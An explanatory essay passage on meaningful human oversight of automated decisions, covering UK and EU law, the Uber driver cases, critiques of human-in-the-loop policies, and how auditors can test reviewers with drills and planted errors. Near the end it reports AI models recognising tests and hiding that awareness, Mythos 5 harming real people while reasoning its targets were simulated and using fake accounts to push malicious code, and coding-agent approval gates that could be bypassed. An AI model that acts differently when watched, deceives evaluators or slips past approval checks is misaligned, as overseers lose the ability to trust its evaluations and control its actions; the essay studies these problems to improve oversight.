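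In the UK, this test is now written into law. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with new articles, under which a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. In most cases, organisations no longer need one of the old exceptions to make such decisions, although the law still restricts those that use sensitive data, such as health records. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. The change took effect on 5 February 2026 and is not retroactive.

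Under the safeguards in Article 22C, an organisation must tell people about significant automated decisions, let them make representations, give them access to human intervention after the decision and let them contest the outcome. Article 22C does not apply if a human was meaningfully involved before the decision.

The two roles need different evidence. For the earlier role, Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* says an employer must ensure that someone has the authority to change the decision and can influence it before it takes effect. An organisation relying on Article 22C would instead have to show that people can reach someone who will reconsider their case.

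The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, updated its draft guidance on the new law in March 2026 (*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, 2026). A few weeks later, its *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reported evidence that organisations were implementing meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

### How Uber's claimed review failed in court

A Dutch case against Uber shows how a court can assess a claim of human review. Uber had closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud and told them the decisions were final. The drivers argued that software had made those decisions without meaningful human involvement.

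Uber replied that software called ERAF first checked for fraud using dozens of rules, and that two members of its operational risk team then made the decision. Internal protocols required them to analyse facts beyond those the software provided before confirming or ruling out fraud. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the team was in Kraków, and Uber claimed that its members had investigated each case manually.

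Uber had already relied on this "Operational Risk team" in the district court, which accepted its explanation (EU Law Analysis, 2021). On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected that explanation for three of the four drivers. Uber had not explained how its employees had influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted those drivers or let them give their side. The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a suspended driver and based its decision on that conversation. It found that Uber had not shown the review to be much more than "a purely symbolic act".

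The fourth driver lost on this point. Uber said it had interviewed this driver before closing the account, and nobody disputed that. The court found that the interview made it sufficiently plausible that a person had really intervened.

The court wanted evidence of what Uber's employees had done, but Uber's protocols described only what they were supposed to do. Case notes showing facts that the software had not considered would probably have helped, as would a record of flagged drivers whom the team had cleared. Such a record would show that reviewers sometimes changed the outcome, though not that they cleared the right people (see the earlier discussion of override rates).

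An interview is weak evidence of effective oversight, because an employee could interview every driver for ten minutes and then uphold every alert. The court had to decide whether a person had taken part, which is a much easier standard to meet than whether the person could catch the software's errors.

The ruling is still useful because the court held the lack of evidence against Uber. Uber could have produced its own records of what happened in Kraków, which the drivers could hardly have known. A company that wants to rely on human review therefore has good reason to keep evidence of it from the start.

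Uber had also refused to explain its automated decisions to the drivers, arguing that the information contained trade secrets and could help people evade its fraud checks. The court held that these reasons could not justify a complete refusal. ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, an account by a drivers' union, says the district court later found that Uber had not obeyed the order in the case of two drivers. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) dates that ruling to October 2023. The penalty was for withholding information that drivers need to challenge a decision.

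### Later decisions on automated scores and suspensions

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that automatically producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score to decide whether to offer a contract. A bank employee's signature on the refusal therefore does not necessarily take the process outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

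In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French authority that worked with it on the case. The case began with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers, and Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) says it covered Uber's practices between 2018 and 2022. The Dutch authority found that no human intervened when Uber temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud, or when it suspended or permanently removed them for low ratings. The fine also covered insufficient information about profiling, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a notice from the EDPB, which coordinates Europe's data protection authorities.

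Uber disputes part of this, saying it never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands data protection authority fines Uber EUR825m over automated suspensions*. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Uber has appealed.

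The fine is much larger than anything in the earlier case, but the decision is a poorer guide to what makes a review meaningful, because the authority found no review to assess. Its main lesson for oversight is that a careful review a week after a driver is suspended may come too late to count as involvement in the suspension, because the driver loses income immediately.

Hennis (2026) notes in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* that Uber owed its drivers meaningful human involvement even though it had built the system itself. Article 22 of the GDPR does not separate developers from deployers as the AI Act does, so a company that buys its software cannot assume that the seller's compliance with Article 14 of the AI Act will satisfy Article 22.

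The UK might treat some of these decisions differently. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, the draft leaves out systems that only apply rules a person has already set, such as declining a certain type of payment card. A company could argue that removing every driver below a fixed rating also only applies a rule. That argument would be weak if the ratings are themselves a way of evaluating people, but the ICO's example doesn't settle whether it would fail.

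### Mistaken assumptions about overseers

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) examines why human involvement so often falls short. It was published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, and discusses twelve common assumptions about the technology, the people and how they interact. Several of its cases describe organisations that gave people an oversight role without the means to perform it. The paper disclaims any legal interpretation, so a company cannot treat it as a statement of what Article 22 requires.

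| Assumption | Case against it |
|---|---|
| Overseers have authority to decide | The UK exams regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how its 2020 grading algorithm worked. |
| Overseers can override the system | Polish employment advisers could change how an algorithm classified job seekers, but they had heavy workloads, and some managers discouraged or forbade overrides. |
| Overseers know what to do | Judges and police in Spain's Basque Country reportedly often lacked the training to interpret a tool that estimates the risk of severe partner violence. |
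| Overseers want to reduce harm | Australian officials processed automated welfare debt notices without proper review, under targets that favoured volume over accuracy. |
| A human check makes up for a weak system | Many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge IBM's Watson for Oncology, which sometimes recommended unsafe treatments. |

The Polish case shows why a regulator should look beyond the software. The advisers had formal authority to override it, and an inspector testing the override function might have found nothing wrong. The inspector would have needed to ask what happened to advisers who overrode the software.

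The EDPS also warns against assuming that explanations improve oversight. In an experiment it describes, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients. When a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation, the clinicians chose significantly less accurately. An explanation that satisfies the clause on interpreting outputs could therefore make a reviewer worse at rejecting wrong ones.

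The EDPS suggests that when people rely heavily on systems that only make recommendations, organisations should presume that the decisions are automated and apply effective oversight. Organisations would then gain less from adding a nominal reviewer. However, someone would have to decide how much reliance counts as heavy. A rule based only on how often people follow the AI could miss its influence on people who often override it, like the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment.

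The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights likewise found that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" for meaningful involvement (*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published 14 September 2026, quoted in Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*). The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to form an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output. Its report also calls for an AI Bill and a new regulator.

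This standard is hard to meet, since the heart-sound experiment showed how easily advice can shape a physician's view even after they have made their own judgement. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that a reviewer needs permission and practical power to act in the time available. The committee's report makes recommendations to the government, so neither point changes what a court must accept today.

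### Do oversight rules protect flawed systems?

Ben Green's objections to human oversight policies go beyond how they define involvement. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), his review of 41 policies, argues that they often ask people to do things that, according to the evidence, people cannot do reliably. He also argues that the policies make flawed or controversial algorithms look acceptable, because an agency can answer criticism by saying that a person makes the final decision. The agency and its supplier may then avoid responsibility for harm the algorithm causes.

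In one EDPS example that fits this concern, police in Durham, England, introduced a tool in 2017 that rated suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but the EDPS says they frequently followed the tool's recommendation. Frequent agreement doesn't prove that the officers deferred to the tool, since its recommendations may have been good. But in a debate about whether police should use such a tool at all, pointing to the officers' discretion could make the tool sound less influential than it was.

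Green proposes moving from human oversight to institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it and provide empirical evidence that the planned form of human oversight works. The public could then review that case, and the agency could not proceed without democratic approval. The agency would thus have to produce its evidence before anyone was affected, whereas Uber had to defend its review after drivers had lost their accounts.

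Putting the burden there seems right, but it would be expensive, and the evidence might not stay valid. A trial of 30 officers using one version of a tool gives little evidence of how they would perform with a version whose errors are rarer and subtler. Green's proposal is about government, and its second step has no obvious counterpart in a private company. A regulator could still require an employer or a lender to take the first step.

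Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, describe a related mistake they call the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A policymaker sees that algorithms handle unusual situations badly and that people can handle them well, so adds a person, but overlooks the new problems that arise when the two work together. For example, a slow person may hold up a fast machine, or the machine may leave the person too little time to use their judgement.

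Crootof and colleagues cite the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant as an example. Faulty instruments showed an open valve as closed, and no instrument showed whether water covered the reactor core. Staff relying on these instruments took actions that uncovered the core, so the accident could look like human error. Another operator reading the same instruments would probably have helped little.

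Crootof and colleagues argue that regulators should cover the whole system of people and machines, including the interface, the training and the organisation around them. They cite the regulation of railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices as models, and the 2021 draft of the AI Act as an example to avoid. Their advice is compatible with Green's but less sceptical of human involvement. Green would require an agency to prove that a person can do the job before relying on one, while Crootof and colleagues focus on defining the job and designing the system around it.

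### The reviewer as someone to appeal to

A strong reply to Green is that human reviewers serve purposes besides catching errors. Crootof and colleagues list nine possible roles, including protecting people's dignity, justifying decisions and providing accountability. A driver who loses an account may reasonably want someone to listen, give reasons and reconsider, even if the software is usually right. On this view, it would be wrong to abolish human review merely because reviewers catch few of the errors.

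But this reply supports only reviewers whom people can reach. A driver can't argue with an unnamed employee who confirms an alert without contacting them. Crick points out that people also need to know that AI influenced a decision and understand their case well enough to challenge it. The evidence for this kind of review would include how many people contested decisions, how long they waited and how often the outcome changed.

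Appeals can improve accuracy too, because people have more reason to contest wrong decisions than right ones. Suppose software closes 10,000 drivers' accounts and 200 of the closures are wrong. If 80% of the wrongly treated drivers appeal, along with 10% of the others, a reviewer receives 160 wrong closures and 980 correct ones. With the 60% detection rate and 5% false override rate used earlier, the reviewer correctly restores 96 accounts and wrongly restores 49, leaving 153 wrong outcomes in total. If the same reviewer checked all 10,000 closures, there would be 570 wrong outcomes, compared with 200 without any review.

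The reviewer might do better than this, since drivers can supply evidence that the software never had. But 40 wrongly treated drivers in the example never appeal, perhaps because they don't know how or don't have the time. Appeals also rarely expose errors in a person's favour, such as when the software clears a dangerous driver. An organisation would need another way to find those.

When oversight fails, a reviewer can easily become the moral crumple zone described in the previous section, as the operator in the Tempe crash partly did. In the Dutch cases, the court and the regulator held Uber responsible, not the employees in Kraków. Holding the company responsible is a better way to encourage effective oversight, because the company decides how many reviewers to hire, how long they have for each case and whether they may overrule the software.

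Responsibility can still end up with an organisation that had little control over the system. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that large AI developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, and that these organisations often have fewer resources and are not best placed to identify risks. A small employer might train its reviewers well and still be unable to tell that an update had made its recruitment software less accurate for one group of applicants. The developer could test for that before releasing the update.

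## Testing oversight in a working system

An auditor can confirm in a minute that a system has a stop button, but finding out whether overseers press it when they should takes much longer. In their 2025 paper on testing compliance with the AI Act, Langer and colleagues expect audits to fall somewhere between a cheap checklist and an expensive empirical test. The checklist is drawn from Article 14 and includes items such as whether the overseer has had adequate training and whether there is a stop button. In the empirical test, overseers monitor the system for a set time, and researchers record which bad outputs the overseers detect and whether they override them correctly.

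An organisation can satisfy every item on a checklist and still have oversight that doesn't work. An empirical test avoids this problem, but it requires people who can run and interpret behavioural studies, and a result from one workplace may not hold in another. It is also unclear how often to repeat the test. Langer and colleagues mention software updates and staff changes as possible triggers, and either could happen several times a year.

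They suggest adding an empirical test when a checklist doesn't give a clear enough result. But a clear pass can be the most misleading result, so a high-risk system should be tested even if it meets every item on the checklist. A checklist is better for failing systems than for passing them. If nobody can stop a system, for example, no experiment is needed to show that its oversight is inadequate. The cost of testing is an obstacle for small organisations. A supplier or trade body could perhaps prepare the test materials for many of them, though each would still have to test its own staff under its own workload.

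### An audit of a benefits office

Suppose a benefits office uses an AI to recommend whether to grant, change or refuse each claim, and a caseworker approves or overrides the recommendation. Twelve caseworkers each handle about 40 claims a day, or roughly 10,000 a month in total. An audit of their oversight could have five steps.

| Step | Conditions it tests | Example of a failing result |
|---|---|---|
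| Document roles and powers | None directly, but it records what the office claims about all four | Two people each think the other checks refusals |
| Trace real decisions | Epistemic access and causal power | The refusal letter went out before the caseworker opened the file |
| Drill the stop and override controls | Causal power | A rejected payment is still paid |
| Plant errors in normal work | Mainly epistemic access and self-control | Caseworkers approve half of the planted errors |
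| Interview overseers | Self-control and fitting intentions | Caseworkers say that overriding the AI hurts their appraisals |

For the documents, the office could use the template by Gaube and colleagues. One part describes the work, including what the AI does, its known failure modes and how much discretion its users have. Another describes the oversight, including who does it, what authority they have, what technology they rely on and how that technology might fail. The last part describes the process, including what signals overseers receive, how often they receive them and how they can intervene. Gaube and colleagues recommend filling in the oversight parts separately for people who check single cases, people who look for patterns across many cases and people who enforce legal requirements.

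An entry is most useful if a later step could prove it false. "Caseworkers have appropriate authority" is too vague to test. "A caseworker can reject any recommendation without a manager's approval, and a rejection made before 6 p.m. stops that day's payment" gives the auditors two things to check.

Gaube and colleagues tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, writing down the roles revealed that two overseers shared responsibility, so each might leave a problem to the other. These trials suggest the template can expose gaps on paper, but they did not measure whether people who used it caught more errors.

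### Tracing real decisions

The auditors next pick some of last month's decisions at random and reconstruct each one from the office's records. They find out when the recommendation appeared, what the caseworker could see, what the caseworker decided and when the decision took effect. They then check whether the caseworker had the relevant evidence in time and whether rejecting the recommendation would have changed the result.

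An AI may misread a payslip and wrongly recommend refusing a claim. If the caseworker's screen shows the income figure but not the payslip, the caseworker has no good way to spot the mistake. If the software sends the refusal letter before the caseworker signs it off, spotting the mistake at that stage won't stop the letter.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) applies this kind of check to software that writes and runs code, using the four conditions from Sterz and colleagues. The evidence for causal power would be records of what happened after someone rejected, changed or cancelled an action, or let it time out. The evidence on epistemic access would be logs that the reviewer could not open and context that was missing.

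Jarmak's own approval queue failed the check. It was meant to reserve certain decisions for a person, but scripts could bypass the approval step when some components were missing. The software also built commands without validating them, so there was no firm guarantee that the command it ran was the one the reviewer had approved. Another of Jarmak's systems had a safeguard that was meant to block code changes until there was a reproducible failure to fix, but it blocked nothing when a program it depended on was missing, which engineers call failing open.

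These cases come from one developer and, as Jarmak says, cannot establish how often such gates fail. But they illustrate why the auditors need records of what the software did as well as a diagram of what it should do. In the benefits office, the auditors might find that an overnight job approves any claim that has waited three days, or that caseworkers can still approve claims while the document viewer is down.

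Jarmak also points out that code is unusually easy to review, because the reviewer can inspect the exact change, run tests and delay the decision. A benefits claim, however, may depend on a phone call that nobody recorded in the file. The auditors should therefore look for evidence that never reached the system, perhaps by contacting a few claimants.

### Drilling the stop and override controls

Most traced decisions will be approvals, which reveal little about whether a rejection works. A drill tests the controls by using them on purpose. It should take place in a copy of the system or on dummy claims, because a failed drill on a live claim could cut off somebody's income.

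A caseworker rejects one claim, changes another, cancels a third after approving it and lets a fourth time out. The auditors then check the payment records, because an on-screen "rejected" message doesn't prove that the payment stopped. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, likewise warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control. They recommend comparing what happened with what the person wanted, instead of asking the model that acted whether it succeeded.

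Jarmak suggests making each component that a control depends on fail in turn, and trying expired approvals and alternative routes. If someone alters a claim after approval in a way that changes what was authorised, the system should require a new approval. The person running the drill should use a caseworker's ordinary login, because an administrator may have powers that caseworkers lack.

The conditions of a test matter as much as the control being tested. On the 737 MAX, the manual trim wheel could be too hard to turn at high speed. In the benefits office, the difficult moment might be 5:55 p.m., when the payment file is about to go out and the stop takes ten minutes to work.

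Software tends to fail in the same way under the same conditions, so five drills under different conditions would probably reveal more than one drill repeated twenty times on quiet mornings. The auditors should also record what else each stop disrupts. If rejecting one suspicious claim freezes 400 others, the control works but caseworkers will be reluctant to use it.

### Planting errors in normal work

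A drill tests whether caseworkers can reject an output, but they know in advance that they should. To find out whether they notice errors by themselves, the auditors can attach wrong recommendations to claims with known correct answers and put these claims into the normal queue. The share of wrong recommendations that caseworkers reject estimates their detection rate. Anthropic used this method when it inserted one dangerous command into each tester's coding session.

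A caseworker who catches an error had enough information, attention and willingness to reject it. If the caseworker misses one, the auditors can trace the case like any other to find out which of these was lacking, for instance by checking whether the caseworker opened the payslip.

Airports have done something similar for more than 25 years. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) describes the US aviation regulator's plan to introduce threat image projection, in which software inserts fake images of guns and other dangerous items into X-rays of passengers' bags. The software records whether the screener responds, and airports use the results to measure screeners' performance. The images also keep screeners in practice, since most will hardly ever see a real bomb.

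The best evidence on how well this works comes from a European airport. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed about 1.2 million projected images shown to 728 screeners over four years. The software added an image to 2.9% of bags. The researchers compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their baggage.

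Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on projected images had nearly 50% higher odds of catching a real item in the covert tests. But screeners caught only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for projected images. Buser and colleagues conclude that a screener who scores 90% on the images should not be expected to catch 90% of real threats. By analogy, planted errors are better for comparing groups of reviewers, or the same group over time, than for measuring exactly how many real errors they catch.

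These screeners were searching bags themselves, not checking an AI's conclusions, so the study provides no evidence about deference to a machine. But it shows that planted items can measure something real in a busy workplace. Test errors for benefits claims would be harder to create than X-ray images, because someone has to make every document in a claim consistent with the others.

### How many planted errors are enough

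If caseworkers catch 20 out of 20 planted errors, their true detection rate could still be well below 100%. People who catch 90% of errors would catch 20 in a row about 12% of the time. A cautious auditor therefore reports the lowest detection rate reasonably compatible with the result. At one-sided 95% confidence, this is the rate at which caseworkers would do at least this well only 5% of the time.

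When reviewers catch all n planted errors, that rate is the solution of

pⁿ = 0.05, or p = 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 errors, p is 0.86, so catching all of them supports a detection rate of at least 86%. If reviewers miss some, the auditor needs to use the binomial distribution, which most statistical software includes. The last column of the table shows what each result would mean for 10,000 claims if the AI is wrong on 200 of them.

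| Planted errors caught | Detection rate supported | Real errors that could get through |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8 | at least 69% | up to 62 |
| 20 of 20 | at least 86% | up to 28 |
| 45 of 50 | at least about 80% | up to about 40 |
| 59 of 59 | at least 95% | up to 10 |
| 92 of 93 | at least 95% | up to 10 |

Showing that reviewers catch at least 95% of errors is difficult. Even reviewers who catch 99% of errors would miss at least one of 59 planted errors about 45% of the time, and so fail the test. If the office plants 93 errors and allows one miss, the same reviewers would pass about 76% of the time. The auditors should choose the number of planted errors beforehand and count every attempt. A team with a true rate of exactly 95% has only a 5% chance of catching all 59, but if it can take the test four times and report the best result, its chance rises to 18%.

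The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, meaning that catching one error doesn't make catching another more or less likely once the overall rate is known. Planting fifty-nine copies of the same misread payslip would break this assumption, as would a caseworker warning colleagues about a planted claim, or testing only the best caseworkers. If ten caseworkers catch every error and two approve every claim, the office's detection rate is 83%, but it will score 100% if all the planted errors go to the ten.

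Auditors can reduce these problems by assigning errors at random across caseworkers, times of day and types of claim. Some dependence between results will remain because caseworkers differ in skill. If each of the twelve caseworkers is assigned eight errors, and results from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the 96 trials provide about as much information as 56 independent ones after a standard correction.

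Planted errors measure only the detection rate, so a caseworker could score perfectly by rejecting every recommendation. The airport data had the same gap, because researchers could not use them to calculate a false alarm rate. In an office, an expert can recheck a sample of rejected recommendations to estimate how many were correct. Auditors could also add claims whose recommendations they know are correct. To show with the same level of confidence that a reviewer's rate of wrong rejections is below the 1.2% break-even limit from the earlier example, they would need about 250 such claims without a single wrong rejection.

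The same arithmetic applies to tracing. If the auditors trace 59 random decisions and find that the caseworker could have changed every one, this supports the claim that the caseworker could have changed at least 95% of all decisions.

### Removing planted errors and treating staff fairly

A planted error must never affect a real person. At the airport, when a screener responded to a fictional item, the software immediately identified it as fictional. The screener then had to examine the bag again without it, because the bag might also contain a real threat. If the benefits office plants a wrong recommendation on a live claim, it should then restore the original recommendation and have the caseworker decide again.

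It would be safer to use altered copies of closed claims, with bank details that cannot receive money. The software should hold these claims after the caseworker's decision, and someone outside the team should check every day that the number removed equals the number planted. A hospital should use archived scans instead of altering those of patients waiting for a result. Planted cases must also stay out of official statistics and data used to train the next version of the AI.

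Secret tests can damage trust, so the office should tell staff that it plants errors, but not which claims contain them. The airport's screeners knew about the projected images. A low score can still have serious consequences. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta and colleagues, 2022) reports that screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before returning to screening.

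A month of planted errors is far too little evidence to treat individual caseworkers this way. If the office plants one error in every hundred claims, each caseworker gets about eight a month. Someone who catches 90% of errors on average would still miss two or more of the eight about 19% of the time. In a team of twelve such people, about two would look bad each month by chance.

Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the differences between screeners' scores that reflects real differences in performance. When the average hit rate was below 90%, a reliability of 0.7 required roughly 100 images per screener, or about a year of planted errors in the benefits office. A reliability of 0.7 is enough to compare groups, but decisions about individuals need at least 0.8 and ideally above 0.9. Reaching 0.9 required between 357 and 728 images per screener in six months, depending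 on the period, while the average screener saw 345. The office should therefore use monthly results to judge its own arrangements and individual misses for feedback.

### When planted errors differ from real ones

Reviewers may learn to spot the test instead of the error. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 projected images, and the screeners judged 34% of them unrealistic. Some items seemed to pass through other objects in the bag, and others were in places where no attacker would hide them, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Images were judged unrealistic much more often when the software projected an item onto loose belongings in a tray (65%) than onto a bag (8%).

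Familiarity with the test images can have a similar effect. Hit rates at the airport rose over the four years, and Buser and colleagues could not tell how much of the rise came from better screeners and how much from screeners recognising the same images. They recommend replacing more of the easy images when the average hit rate approaches 90%. A benefits office could reduce this problem by copying real errors from past appeals and using each one only a few times.

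Planting errors also makes errors more common, and people are better at finding things they encounter often. If the AI is wrong on 0.2% of claims, planting errors in another 1% makes caseworkers encounter errors six times as often. The measured detection rate may then be accurate while the planting continues but too high once it stops. A permanent low-level programme is therefore better than one intensive month before an inspection.

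A test's detection rate also depends on its mix of errors. The earlier reviewer catches 90% of obvious errors, 20% of subtle ones and 69% overall. A test with only obvious errors would give a detection rate of 90%, and one with equal numbers of each would give 55%. The auditors can recover the 69% from the second test by weighting the detection rate for each type by how common that type is in the working system. They need to re-estimate how common each type is after each round of fixes, because fixes tend to leave the subtle errors.

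### Asking overseers about pressure and dissent

A caseworker may miss an error because the daily target leaves ten minutes for each claim, or may notice it and let it pass to avoid an argument. Records rarely show which happened, so the auditors have to ask the caseworker. It helps to ask about particular events, such as when the caseworker last overrode the AI, how long it took and what the manager said. The auditors could also ask whether the caseworker has ever approved something that seemed wrong, and what would happen to someone who overrode the AI twice as often as everyone else.

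Jarmak recommends asking people with different roles what they think happens after a rejection and who could have stopped an action, then comparing their answers with the records. The method comes from a 2025 study by Suryana and colleagues, who interviewed 103 users of partly automated cars and found gaps between what the users expected the cars to do and what the cars did. If caseworkers in the benefits office believe a rejected claim goes to a specialist, but the traces show it returning to the same queue with the same recommendation, the auditors have found a problem they would have missed by using only the interviews or only the traces.

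Interviews are weak evidence by themselves, as the Tempe operator's account of the crash showed. Caseworkers may also fear that their manager will read their answers, so someone from outside the office should conduct the interviews and leave names out of the report. The auditors can check complaints of pressure against staffing records and targets, and find out what happened to the caseworkers who overrode the system most often. Interviews may still be the only way to discover that managers forbid overrides, as some did in the Polish employment offices.

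Auditors should also plant some errors at the times when staff say they are under the most pressure. If caseworkers say that the last days of the month are unbearable, for example, some of the errors should fall on those days. Auditors should also record how much harm each miss would have done, because a count of misses alone can hide the effect of pressure. Jarmak cites a 2024 pathology study by Rosbach and colleagues in which time pressure made errors from automation bias more severe but no more frequent.

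### Errors that the auditors cannot recognise

The most serious limit on this method is that someone has to know that something is an error to plant it, and the errors that most need testing may be ones that nobody in the office would recognise. Reweighting doesn't help with a type of error the auditors have never seen. The failure of Wen and colleagues' probe, described earlier, shows that success on deliberate errors may not carry over to errors that arise in ordinary training.

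The AI may also behave differently during a test. Planted errors avoid this problem in a sense, since the auditors change the recommendation after the AI has produced it. But the office also needs to know what errors the AI makes in normal use, and a staged evaluation may measure these incorrectly if the AI can tell it is being tested.

Findings from 2026 suggest that models recognising tests is a growing concern with the most advanced systems. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) says that Anthropic reported signs in 43% of its automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice, compared with 32% to 36% for earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour, so nobody outside the company can correct the test results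 for it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

A model can also make the opposite mistake and take a real situation for a simulated one. In the AI Security Institute's July incident, Mythos 5 took actions that affected real people in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour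 as important evidence even when the model seems to believe that nothing is real. This is sensible, since a model that misjudges what is real in a test could make the same mistake in deployment.

Good behaviour in a test is harder to interpret than bad behaviour. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the Institute disagree about whether newer models behaved better because they were better trained or because they were aware of the test. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) also reports the Institute's finding that many of the properties that help people catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than the Institute expected.

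A benefits office's AI may be much simpler than these models and unable to recognise a test. But if it is built on a recent language model, the office should rely more on samples of the AI's ordinary work than on staged evaluations.

### Checking outcomes with independent evidence

Investigators can find unfamiliar errors by re-examining a random sample of finished decisions as thoroughly as possible, because they don't need to know in advance what kind of mistake to look for. If they re-examine 300 decisions and find nothing wrong, that is evidence, at one-sided 95% confidence, that the error rate after review is below 1%.

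Reviewers who check a caseworker's decision should use evidence that did not come through the AI, such as the employer's payroll records or a conversation with the claimant. If they read only the AI's summary of the file, they may repeat the caseworker's mistake. Hospitals can compare a scan result with a later diagnosis, but a missed cancer may take years to appear. Appeals also provide outcomes to check decisions against, but only for decisions that were contested.

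A random sample measures the detection rate poorly because it contains so few errors. *Randomization to Reduce Terror Threats at Large Venues* (2025) gives the example of a stadium where guards find 70% of forbidden items and then thoroughly search a random 10% of the people they have let in. If visitors bring thirty such items, the second search will find about one. Covert tests do measure the detection rate, but they don't show how many real threats there are.

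The two methods can therefore check each other. Suppose planted errors suggest that the caseworkers catch 95% of errors, and the office believes the AI is wrong on 2% of claims. About 0.1% of decisions should then contain an AI error that the caseworker missed, so a sample of 300 should contain none or perhaps one. If the investigators find six, either the planted errors were too easy or the AI is wrong far more often than the office thinks. The auditors might not know which, but they would know not to rely on the 95% figure. They could then model the next planted errors on the six real ones.

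### Retesting and withdrawing the system

An audit result applies to one version of the AI, one group of reviewers and one workload. After an update, the AI may make fewer errors, but of a kind caseworkers have never seen. Repeating the audit with the old planted errors would show only whether caseworkers still catch those, so the office needs examples of the new version's errors, ideally from a trial run on claims with known answers.

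A retest can be smaller than the original audit if it only needs to detect a large decline. If the detection rate has fallen to 80%, caseworkers have about a 1% chance of catching 20 out of 20. But the office must know when an update happens, and a supplier may change a model without telling its customers. A contract that requires notice would help, and so would a daily run of cases with known answers, as suggested earlier for the heart-sound AI.

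Before the audit, the office should decide which results would make it stop using the system and who has the authority to order the stop. Otherwise, managers who have already paid for the software will be tempted to explain away a bad result. The office won't always need to withdraw the whole system. If caseworkers catch errors in simple claims but miss them in disability claims, it could have people handle disability claims without the AI and keep using it for the rest.

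A failed test shows that the office can't rely on its reviewers to catch the AI's errors. The AI may still be more accurate than caseworkers working alone, in which case withdrawing it could lead to more wrong decisions. An office might reasonably keep such a system where the law allows it, but it would have to justify keeping it by the AI's measured accuracy and stop describing its caseworkers as a safeguard.

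Withdrawal also has to be possible in practice. If a claim takes half an hour to decide by hand, 10,000 claims a month take 5,000 hours, and twelve caseworkers can work fewer than 1,800. An office that has cut its staff to match the AI's speed can switch the system off only by leaving most claimants waiting. Its managers would then have a pseudo-option of their own, and they should find that out in a drill, before an audit fails.
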